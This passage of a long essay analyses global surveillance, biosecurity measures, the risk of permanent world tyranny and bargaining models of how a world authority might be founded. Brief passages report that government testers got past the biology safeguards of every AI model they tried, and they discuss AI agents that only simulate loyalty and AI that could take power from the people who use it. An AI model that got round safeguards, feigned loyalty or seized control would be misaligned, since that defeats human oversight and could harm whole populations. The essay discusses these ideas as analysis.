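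Suppose each successful plot destroys one city. Without the system, 8,000 plotters could destroy every large city on earth several times over, but with it they would destroy only eight. If a million people died in each, the 8 million deaths would be less than 1 per cent of the 1.2 billion that Bostrom counts as devastation, so the system would have prevented devastation by his standard.

If one successful plot destroys everything, missing eight plotters is as bad as missing all 8,000. The table shows the chance of stopping all of them, assuming the system catches or misses each one independently.

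| Share of plotters caught | Average number missed | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99% |

Probably fewer people would want to destroy everything than would want to destroy a city. Someone might attack a city for revenge or extortion, but neither motive would give him a reason to kill his own family and supporters. If only eight people in the world wanted to end civilisation, a surveillance system that caught 99.9 per cent of such people would have about a 99 per cent chance of stopping all eight. But if eight more appeared every year, its chance of stopping everyone for a century would be about 45 per cent.

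The real odds could be worse, because plotters can learn from one another. People have repeatedly found ways to fool software that recognises images, and one such trick might hide hundreds of plotters at once. A plotter might also get a job with the surveillance system and set it to ignore him.

Ćirković thinks surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to stop. He proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise many of those who would destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade.

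A novel is weak evidence for this, though scholars have written a great deal about the nihilism that totalitarian movements encourage. The size of the effect matters less if the system catches nearly everyone. If surveillance doubled the number of plotters from 8,000 to 16,000, a system that caught 99.9 per cent of them would miss 16, which is still far better than leaving the original 8,000 alone. A system that caught only half would miss 8,000, so the increase in plotters would cancel the whole benefit.

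### What happens after an alarm

The system would also flag innocent people. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would flag 8 million of them, or about 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To stay within that limit, the rate could be no higher than 0.01 per cent, and governments would still imprison 800,000 innocent people.

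These rates mean little without a period of time. If the limit of 0.01 per cent applied to a whole year, the average person would face one false alarm every 10,000 years. But a freedom tag would monitor its wearer all day. If the computer made one judgement about each person every day, it could wrongly accuse someone in only about one of every 3.65 million judgements and still stay within that yearly limit.

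Bostrom says the feasibility of surveillance depends on how long plotters' preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from lawful activities. A secret uranium enrichment plant resembles few other things, whereas someone putting together glass, metal and a battery might be mending a torch.

False alarms are much less serious if they lead only to a closer look. If officers spent ten minutes on each of 8 million alarms, they would need about 1.3 million hours, a year's work for fewer than 700 people. But if they wrongly cleared just 1 per cent of the plotters the computer had found, they would let about 80 go, ten times as many as the computer missed. They could easily become careless, because they would be looking for one guilty person among a thousand innocent ones.

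The European Union already works this way on a smaller scale. Computers check air passengers' booking records for signs of terrorism and serious crime, and a person reviews each match. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the system would produce 500,000 false alarms a year even at 99.9 per cent accuracy. The authorities keep the system's accuracy secret, so outsiders don't know the true figure.

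Wernick and colleagues also asked 1,550 Finnish adults how many false alarms they would accept. Each saw an example with 200 passengers and 1 to 30 false alarms, then chose whether to prioritize catching criminals or the privacy of innocent passengers. The researchers estimated from the answers that Finns would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 ferry passengers. The number of real criminals in the example, which ranged from none to four, made no clear difference.

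If it wrongly flagged 26 in every 200 people, a worldwide system could flag a billion innocent people. The Finns' answers suggest that public opposition might not stop such a system, but they were judging something much milder. A flagged passenger faced a check of personal records and perhaps a missed flight, not prison. Finns also have unusually high trust in their police, and Wernick and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to take account of privacy harms to others.

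Nielsen asks whether better design could avoid the choice between safety and liberty. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means strong technical and legal safeguards, since nobody can prove mathematically how an institution will behave. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious ways to improve them.

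Some of the tools exist. Cryptographers have designed a way for police to find which phones were near several crime scenes without learning the numbers of the other phones there. The method works because the police know what pattern to look for. With a new kind of weapon, they might not know the pattern until somebody had used it.

### Collapse without a plotter

Policing works only against people who do something forbidden, but David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* describes a danger that could come from ordinary business. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and its owner may no longer have the equipment or skill to farm without them. If a system needs 100 parts, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails that year is almost 10 per cent.

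Separate systems may also depend on the same supplier without anyone realizing it. After the 2011 tsunami, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory in Japan. Companies have too little reason to prevent such failures, because a company that goes bankrupt doesn't pay for the damage to everyone else. Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a complete collapse is almost certain.

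That conclusion assumes that people cannot return to simpler systems, that failures are rare enough for complexity to keep building up, and that one failure will spread to others or coincide with them. Manheim thinks each assumption is plausible, but he accepts that better methods of finding weak points could prove him wrong and that the danger is probably not critical yet. Economies have so far recovered from large failures, including the shutdowns of the coronavirus pandemic.

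Manheim favours investing in technologies that make systems more resilient. He thinks effective global governance would also help, but preventive policing would not. A worldwide surveillance system might even add to the problem, because it would be one more system everybody depended on. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million of the computers it was supposed to protect. Governments that trusted the Panopticon might also spend less on vaccines and emergency supplies, which they would need if it failed.

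### Narrower measures

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous germs and check who the customer is. This screening can hinder people who want to build a virus, and it doesn't require watching anybody at home. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them.

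Better software can close some of the gaps. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA-screening programs failed to recognise many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. But even a good program can't stop a customer who orders from a company that doesn't use it, or who buys a machine and makes the DNA himself.

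Licences and controlled access have worked best for plutonium. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Access to dangerous strains also matters in biology. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it harmed nobody because it had only a harmless strain used in vaccines.

Licences are less useful against insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist authorised to work with anthrax at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The United States has since tightened its checks on people with such access, but Bostrom points out that the rules still focus on samples of germs, while the knowledge and tools for making them are becoming more important.

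Defensive technology doesn't require identifying the attacker. Some of Bostrom's critics think most dangerous inventions will have an antidote, and they would speed up all invention to get the antidotes sooner. But an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while defenders have to make their remedy and deliver it almost everywhere.

During the coronavirus pandemic, companies had vaccines ready within a year, and researchers at Imperial College London estimated that they prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. The pandemic still caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, according to the World Health Organization. A deadlier germ could do far more damage before a vaccine was ready.

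Cleaning the air could help from the first day, because it works even when nobody knows which germ is present. At a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling reduced the share of animals infected from 35 to 9.5 per cent. Few buildings have such lamps, so their value in an emergency would depend on installing them beforehand.

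AI companies can also train their models to refuse dangerous questions about biology and use other software to block harmful answers. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. But defeating the biological safeguards took them more than seven hours on one model, up from about ten minutes on a model released six months earlier.

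These safeguards offer little protection if people can download a model and retrain it. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI and the institute found in 2025 that a model trained this way was much harder to retrain for harmful biology, though it could still use dangerous information supplied in a question.

| Measure | Where it helps | What it leaves open |
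|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Type 1 attacks by people who need to buy DNA | Type 1 weapons outside biology; states with their own machines (Type 2a); Types 2b and 0 |
| Licences and controlled access | Type 1 weapons with rare ingredients; some Type 0 accidents, if licensing includes a safety review | Insiders; common materials; Types 2a and 2b |
| Vaccines, clean air and other defences | Types 1, 2a and 0, where the danger is a germ | Attacks that spread too fast; weapons with no defence; most of Type 2b |
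| Limits on AI models | Type 1 attacks by people who lack expertise | Experts; unrestricted models; states (Type 2a); Types 2b and 0 |

No single measure comes close to the 99.9 per cent in the earlier calculation, but together they might. If plotters had to get past four independent barriers that each stopped 80 per cent of attempts, about 0.16 per cent would succeed, or 13 of the 8,000 plotters, compared with eight under the surveillance system. Real barriers are not fully independent, because a skilled biologist would find several of them easier than a beginner would. The calculation also applies only to weapons that all four measures cover, which in practice means biological ones.

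Dangers of Type 2a and Type 2b mostly remain. A government can exempt its own laboratories from all these rules, and a defence can increase the danger if it gives its owner more reason to attack. A good missile shield, for example, makes a first strike safer. General surveillance of citizens would not solve these problems either, so they are a reason for stronger global governance but not for the Panopticon.

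### Dangers nobody can name

The case for watching everybody therefore depends mainly on weapons that individuals could use and that the narrower measures would miss. Nobody knows whether such weapons exist. Nielsen describes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He thinks many people who work on technology assume this without arguing for it.

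No experiment can settle the matter, because both hypotheses are about every technology people might ever invent. Nielsen illustrates the problem with an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain of which has a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in it, and somebody who learned enough chemistry to light the sand might set fire to the whole planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could be in great danger without any reason to suspect it.

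The danger of an invention also depends on people's defences, not only on the laws of physics. A germ that would kill millions in one population may be harmless in another that is immune to it, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire brigades and brick walls. Each general defence that people build makes them a little more likely to survive the next danger, even if they can't predict what it will be.

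Surveillance is less effective against unforeseen dangers, because its operators have to know what to look for. On Nielsen's planet, cameras in every home would have been useless until somebody discovered fire. The Panopticon's advantage would be its speed after a discovery. If instructions for a new weapon appeared online, officials might be able to set the system to watch for it within hours, while a licensing law or a vaccine would take months or years.

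That advantage matters only for a weapon that individuals can make from common materials, that leaves no time to build a defence, and that requires preparations a camera could recognise. Such a weapon is less likely than the vulnerable world hypothesis as a whole, because an arms race, an accident or a climate disaster that no freedom tag would prevent could also make the hypothesis true.

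## 2008 to 2026: the risk of a permanent world tyranny

A surveillance system good enough to stop every plotter could also stop every revolution. Bostrom warned that a bad singleton would lack the foreign rivals that limit the damage a bad state can do.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not the same as permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. For a world state, this means asking what has ended or softened dictatorships so far, and how much of that would remain under a single government.

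### How dictatorships end

Foreign armies ended some of the worst dictatorships. The Allies destroyed the Nazi government in 1945, and Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979.

Elite coups have long threatened dictators more than popular protest has, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. In one data set cited in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular removals of leaders between 1945 and 2015. But a coup may replace the ruler without ending autocracy. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, which covers 280 autocratic regimes, reports that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

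A dictator's death in office rarely brings down the regime. *When Dictators Die*, by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when the leader left some other way, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Part of the gap is probably due to how long these dictators had ruled. They had been in power for 16 years on average, against seven for the others, which gave them more time to remove their rivals, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explained at Good Authority.

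A regime that survives its leader can still change a great deal. The Communist Party kept power after Stalin died in 1953, but his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, released most of Stalin's slave labourers. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2003) found that economic growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat's death.

Emigration has also weakened dictatorships. East Germany lost so many people that it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep the rest in. When Hungary let East Germans cross its border to the West in September 1989, the exodus helped bring down the Wall within two months. Nobody could escape a world government by emigrating, and this is a central objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*.

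| What ended or softened the dictatorship | Example | In a world state |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat from outside | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Gone |
| Emigration | East Germany, 1989 | Gone |
| Comparison with richer neighbours | Soviet Union, 1980s | Gone, apart from memories and records of the past |
| Elite defection | Most irregular removals of leaders since 1945 | Remains, but plotters have no foreign help or refuge |
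| Succession | China after Mao's death in 1976 | Remains, unless rulers stop dying or can choose perfect heirs |

### Caplan's case against world government

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the loss of comparison with neighbours matters most. He calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake human behaviour and uses terror to do it, as Stalin's and Mao's did. Ordinary authoritarian governments mainly want to stay in power, and they have often lasted a long time. Caplan asks whether the major totalitarian governments, which did not last, were bound to fail or were unlucky.

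Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended mostly through bad luck. Hitler fell because he lost a war that his generals had not wanted, and Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life. Some officers did try to kill him in July 1944, but the war was already going badly by then. Stalin and Mao were secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Reform came later, when conditions were better, because new leaders no longer wanted to accept the consequences of terror.

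Caplan traces this change of heart largely to the outside world. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they stopped believing in their own system. A totalitarian government can prevent this by cutting itself off from other countries, as Albania did and North Korea does. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, so it falls behind, and eventually its neighbours can remove it at little risk. If it stays open, it keeps up, but its future leaders lose faith in the system.

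A world government would escape this dilemma because it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Stagnation would also make it safer, since rulers can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than they can judge which changes are dangerous. On Caplan's reading of history, rulers' beliefs matter more than the struggle for recognition that Wendt expected to bring down a despotic world state.

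Caplan expects a world government to form as peaceful unions like the European one spread and merge, or as an agency with a single task expands, rather than through anyone founding a totalitarian world state on purpose. A global environmental agency strong enough to do its job, for example, would end up running much of its members' economic policy. The resulting government would begin as a democracy but might later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. Fear could speed this up, because totalitarian movements have always claimed that some grave danger justified great sacrifices. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people have often overestimated how grave the threats were.

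Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last at least a thousand more, at 5 per cent. He also gave estimates for particular conditions:

- 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall;
- 25 per cent if it falls to one;
- 3 per cent if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they like;
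- 10 per cent if governments regulate the same technology extensively.

These are one person's guesses, as he says himself, and they are not quite consistent. If the risk is 25 per cent once the world becomes one country, and 5 per cent overall, the chance of the world ever becoming one country can't be more than 20 per cent. Yet he writes that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If that means a better than even chance, his overall figure should be at least 12.5 per cent.

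The 250-fold gap between the first two estimates is also less informative than it looks. The 0.1 per cent is low almost by definition, because a totalitarian world government can hardly exist while there are 200 independent countries. That estimate leaves out the possibility that many of those countries become lasting tyrannies. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, and its nuclear weapons make it far harder for richer neighbours to remove the regime than Caplan assumes in his dilemma.

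80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a tyrant who wanted lasting rule would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. That is very hard to do starting from one country. Someone who captured an existing world government would already dominate the world and have no outside competition.

### When rulers no longer need people

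Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 hard-line communists tried to seize power in Moscow, and Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. But special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make tyranny last longer, because the main threat to a regime came from doubters inside the party who hid their views until they reached the top, not from ordinary dissidents. He worried more about brain scans that could find these doubters, genetic engineering that could prevent their birth, and medicine that could keep the ruler alive. Since then, researchers have paid more attention to artificial intelligence, which could remove the need for a party.

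In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a world tyranny could become permanent. He imagines a dominant power with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Its rulers write a constitution and train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. They build police and military robots that obey the AGI, and store copies of it in several places so that nobody can destroy them all. Whenever they suspect that a working copy has drifted from its goal, they reload the original to check it. The original can also settle disputes about what the constitution means.

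The rulers might also solve the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies. If rulers could design the next generation's preferences, they wouldn't need terror, because the population would sincerely support them.

All this depends on machines that nobody has built, but AI can weaken the older checks well before anyone builds them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that systems which help authoritarian rule share features such as centralised data, weak oversight and excessive reliance on automation, whatever kind of government runs them. These systems need not be advanced or even accurate. A world authority founded democratically could therefore have the same weaknesses. Bostrom raises the grimmer possibility that a ruler whose AI police could crush any revolt, and whose robots did all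 the work, would lose two practical reasons for keeping his subjects alive. He adds that such a ruler would also have less to gain from killing them, since he would be secure and very rich.

A tyranny could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first entrench themselves for only ten years, but use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether their rule becomes permanent depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. If the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves each period, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing it. If the chance stays at 10 per cent, they still have a 48 per cent chance of lasting seven periods, or 1,270 years, but they will eventually fall.

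Machines might not be so obedient. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because an AI agent can only simulate loyalty to the party and because automation will leave many citizens unemployed and resentful. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a study of how a small group could seize power, argues that people who use AI to take over a country may lose it to the AI, since they can't easily use other people to keep the AI in check and so have to trust it. Both objections suggest that dictators would be less secure, but their subjects would not get power back if the machines took it.

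### What safeguards would cost

Defenders of a global authority can reply that people have learned to restrain governments, and that a new institution could have restraints from the beginning. But a restraint that prevents tyranny may also leave the authority too weak to prevent a technological catastrophe, so each restraint has to avoid both dangers.

Dividing power among a legislature, an executive and courts is the oldest method of preventing tyranny. Germany's constitution divided power this way, but in 1933 parliament handed its share to Hitler within two months of his becoming chancellor. A world constitution would face the same danger, with no foreign democracies to help restore it. AI adds the problem of speed. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved to work "at human speeds and human capability levels" and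 may not work for a government with a vast AI workforce. A court that takes a year to hear a case can't restrain an executive that rewrites its procedures every night, unless the court has its own fast, independent AI.

How much this weakens the authority depends on its task. Dismantling warheads takes years, so judges have time to approve each search. When instructions for making a dangerous germ appear online, the authority has only hours to act. The constitution could let officials act first and face the court afterwards, but would-be tyrants have often used this kind of emergency power.

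Limiting the authority's remit to weapons can work for nuclear arms, because inspectors can list the rare materials they require. The limit would restrain the authority much less if it also had to control Bostrom's unknown inventions. An authority responsible for every dangerous technology would have to enter laboratories, data centres and perhaps homes, and nobody could say in advance what fell outside its remit. If it held the world's only nuclear weapons, its formal mandate would matter much less than the loyalty of the people guarding them.

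Countries could also keep their own forces as a check on the authority. The United States accounts for about a third of world military spending, so an authority with forces worth 40 per cent of all national forces combined could overpower any single country, while a broad coalition could still overthrow it. The coalition's members would have to act together, though, and each might wait for the others to take the first risk, as states do in other collective action problems.

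Nuclear weapons upset this balance. If only the authority had them, it could threaten the coalition's cities one by one. If nobody was supposed to have them, a member that had hidden ten warheads could defy the authority, however large its conventional army. Deudney's idea of giving a global agency only part of the launch codes is a possible compromise, since neither the agency nor the country storing the weapons could fire them alone. However, either could also block a launch in a real emergency.

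For surveillance, Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", under which officials would see only the information they needed for a legitimate decision, and only if several independent parties agreed. Suppose there are five such parties, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant's control and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing permission in a real emergency.

| Rule | Chance that a tyrant gets enough permissions | Chance that the system stays off in a real emergency |
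|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 23% |
| Any three must agree | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The three-party rule protects quite well against both failures, but only if the parties are independent. A political movement that captured one might capture the others for the same reasons, and a company that supplied software to all five could bypass them all. The keys protect the recordings but not the cameras, so a government with enough police could order its engineers to install new software that needed nobody's permission. Bostrom himself warns that people might subvert the project while building it, that flaws might appear only after years of normal use, and that others might copy the system without its democratic safeguards.

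Of the four safeguards, structured transparency reduces effectiveness the least, and national forces seem the hardest for a tyrant to overcome by persuasion. The two could work together, because divided permissions would make a seizure of power slower and more visible, giving countries with armies more time to respond. Advanced AI could help tyrants defeat both safeguards, but people could also use it to protect themselves. MacAskill's AGI could enforce term limits and free elections as firmly as it could enforce a dictatorship, although any mistake in the constitution would then be very hard to correct.

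### Tyranny without a world authority

Bostrom pointed out in correspondence with Caplan that refusing to create a global authority would not remove the risk of world tyranny. He suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does.

Disasters are one possible route to a permanent world tyranny. After an arsonist burned the German parliament building in February 1933, the government suspended civil liberties by decree within a day, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazis fell. If a germ or a bomb killed millions, many governments might do the same at once, and the most powerful might insist on policing the rest. They might also build surveillance systems in the kind of panic that Bostrom hoped to prevent.

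A permanent world tyranny could also arise through conquest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first country with a breakthrough in AI could keep it secret long enough to subdue the rest, because modern communications would spread it. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb supports his view, since it lasted only four years. By contrast, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the fear that the first country or company to build a superintelligence could use it to shut down every rival program and stay dominant permanently.

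The disagreement is largely about how fast AI would improve itself. A one-year lead makes the leader four times as capable as its rival if capabilities double every six months, but about 4,000 times as capable if they come to double every month. MacAskill expects something closer to monthly doubling, so he thinks one country or alliance would probably end up far stronger than all the others.

A lead in another technology might have a similar effect. In a podcast summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. With that lead, the United States might shut rivals out of space, and its orbiting interceptors might undermine their nuclear deterrents. Rivals could respond with jamming, lasers or attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United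 States to build the capability but not use it, though that restraint would depend on who was in charge.

Even without a conqueror, separate states might not protect people forever. MacAskill points out that if technology made defence much easier than attack, every government could become safe from invasion. Free countries could then stay free, but so could tyrannies stay in power, because invasion was one of the main things that used to end them. Free neighbours would still offer a comparison and perhaps a refuge, which is much better than nothing, except for people who can't leave.

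### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Suppose, purely for illustration, that without a global authority there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With one, the chance falls to 2 per cent, but if humanity survives there is a 15 per cent chance that the authority becomes a permanent tyranny. Free survival is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and life under the tyranny is worth *t*.

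Without the authority, the expected value is 0.90. With it, the chance of free survival is 0.98 × 0.85, or 0.833, and the chance of tyranny is 0.98 × 0.15, or 0.147, so the expected value is 0.833 + 0.147*t*. The authority is therefore better only if *t* is more than about 0.46, which means that life under the tyranny would have to be nearly half as good as life in freedom. Someone who thinks it would be a quarter as good should take the 10 per cent risk of extinction.

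Each row of the table below changes one input and keeps the rest.

| Change | The authority is better if *t* is more than |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Chance of tyranny is 5 per cent instead of 15 | −0.63 |
| Chance of tyranny is 25 per cent, Caplan's figure for a single government | 0.67 |
| Without the authority, survivors also have a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny | 0.22 |
| The catastrophe leaves survivors who recover to a future worth 0.5 | 0.73 |

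Good safeguards make the most difference. If they cut the chance of tyranny to 5 per cent, the authority is worth having even if tyranny is somewhat worse than extinction. But the safeguards must not weaken the authority's protection against catastrophe. If they left the risk of catastrophe at 6 per cent instead of 2, *t* would have to be more than about 0.15 for the authority to be worth having, even with the lower chance of tyranny.

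The last row of the table matters for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

*t* cannot be calculated. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make *t* negative. That seems right for a regime that tortures people forever, but it is less clear for a population designed to be content, whose members would sincerely say that their lives were good.

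## 2014 to 2026: founding a global authority without a war, and the case of advanced AI

Comparing the dangers of catastrophe and tyranny assumes that a global authority already exists, but somebody has to found it first, and the countries it most needs as members are the ones best able to fight it. Rousseau worried about the harm done in founding a federation. Political scientists can now state that worry more exactly, because they have worked out when states fight even though a peaceful agreement would leave all of them better off.

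### Why a bargain that suits everyone can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why sensible governments ever go to war. Suppose two equally strong countries dispute something worth 1, and fighting would destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning what is left, so war is worth 0.4 to each, while an even split without fighting is worth 0.5. As long as war destroys something of value, some peaceful division is better for both.

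One reason they may miss that division is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party cannot be bound to keep its promise once it has gained power. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain a bargain by punishing anyone who cheats, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

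Promises are also unreliable when the bargain makes one side stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands from Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. They lost the war that followed and about a tenth of their territory, but Finland stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Soviet troops into bases in autumn 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three within a year.

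Fearon points out that a weakening state may start a war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army, and Russia could not bind itself to show restraint in the Balkans once that army was ready. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

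*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a condition for how much power has to shift before war becomes rational for governments that care enough about the future. The weakening state prefers to fight now when *D*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys and *D* is the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rival's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, since a chance can't rise by more than 100 points.

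That is somewhat reassuring about nuclear war, which could easily destroy more than half of what the two sides were fighting over. But the reassurance depends on leaders expecting that much damage, and a government that believed its first strike would prevent retaliation might expect very little.

### When would a state join?

A state that hands over its weapons to a new authority faces the same difficulty as the Finns. It may like the authority as designed, but it has to disarm without being sure who will control the weapons in 20 years or whose interests the authority will serve.

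Suppose a state with one main rival would have half of what matters to it, or 0.5, under an impartial authority, but only 0.1 under an authority that the rival had captured. If *q* is the chance of capture, joining is worth 0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*, or 0.5 − 0.4*q*. War now is worth 0.4, as in the earlier example. Continuing a nuclear stand-off would give the state 0.5 if it survives and nothing if it doesn't, so with a 10 per cent risk of ruin, that option is worth 0.45.

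The state joins willingly only if *q* is below 12.5 per cent, because above that it prefers the stand-off. But other countries might found the authority without it, combine their forces and demand that it disarm. That would end the stand-off, and the state would have to submit or fight. It prefers war to submission if *q* is above 25 per cent.

| Chance that the rival captures the authority | Value of joining | If the stand-off can continue | If the others' founding ends the stand-off |
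|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | Joins | Joins |
| 20% | 0.42 | Stays out | Submits |
| 30% | 0.38 | Stays out | Fights |

At 30 per cent, the state would have accepted the stand-off indefinitely, and it fights only because other countries are trying to make the world safe.

These numbers are invented. The more destructive a state expects war to be, the less likely it is to choose it. If war is worth 0.2 instead of 0.4, the state fights only when *q* is above 75 per cent. The example also leaves out the chance that the state will capture the authority itself, which a government might see as a reason to join but its rival would see as a reason not to.

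Founders can lower *q* by dividing control of the weapons, or make capture less harmful. If the state kept some means of defending itself, so that a captured authority would still leave it with 0.3, both thresholds double, to 25 and 50 per cent. Fearon notes that a rising power may have good reason to limit its new strength, since this can save it from attack. In older European diplomacy, states that gained territory were often expected to let their rivals gain some too. The strongest founder of a global authority might similarly accept fewer votes than its power would let it demand.

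None of this lets a government measure *q*, which depends on the politics of an institution that doesn't exist yet and so can't be inspected the way warheads can. Two governments that each put the risk at 15 per cent will both stay out, even if the true figure is 5 per cent and both would gain by joining.

### Treaties, disasters and superpowers

Gradual treaties have the best chance of avoiding a war at the founding. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two countries bargain over land that is itself a source of military strength, so that each concession weakens the country that makes it. The two never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, even though the weaker country faces an endless series of demands. War can come when one concession changes the balance suddenly, as when a country gives up a mountain pass that protects it. Powell calculates that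 the change has to be fairly large, at least 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize.

Western Europe offers an encouraging but limited precedent for a global authority. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel, the raw materials of industrial war, under a common High Authority. France did not have to trust Germany with its survival, because each country kept its own government and the treaty covered only two industries. But American troops stationed in Germany could protect France and Germany from each other, and the founders of a global authority would have no such outside protector.

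Small steps also become harder to find near the end of nuclear disarmament, because the last few warheads matter far more than the first few hundred. And peace in Fearon's model doesn't necessarily benefit the weaker country, which gives up a little at a time and ends up no better off than if it had fought.

A disaster could speed up the founding of an authority by showing governments that the stand-off is more dangerous than they thought, but it would also make war look better by comparison. Suppose that after a regional nuclear war, the state in the example raises its estimate of the risk of ruin from 10 to 30 per cent. The stand-off is now worth only 0.35, less than either an impartial authority or a war. The state now joins if it thinks the chance of capture is below 25 per cent, whereas before the disaster the threshold was 12.5 per cent. If it thinks the chance is above 25 per cent,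 it fights, where before it would have waited. Alarm therefore helps to found an authority only among governments that already trust one another to some extent.

The two world wars fit this fairly well. The victors designed the League of Nations and the United Nations, and the five strongest victors of 1945 kept a veto so that nobody could use the UN against them. That lowered *q* almost to zero for those five, but it also meant that the UN could not disarm any of them.

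One superpower could impose order without anyone's consent, which Bostrom says would in theory satisfy his argument. For its rivals, such an authority is captured from the start, so submitting to it is worth 0.1 in the example. If a war would still destroy a fifth of the prize, they would resist whenever their chance of winning was at least one in eight.

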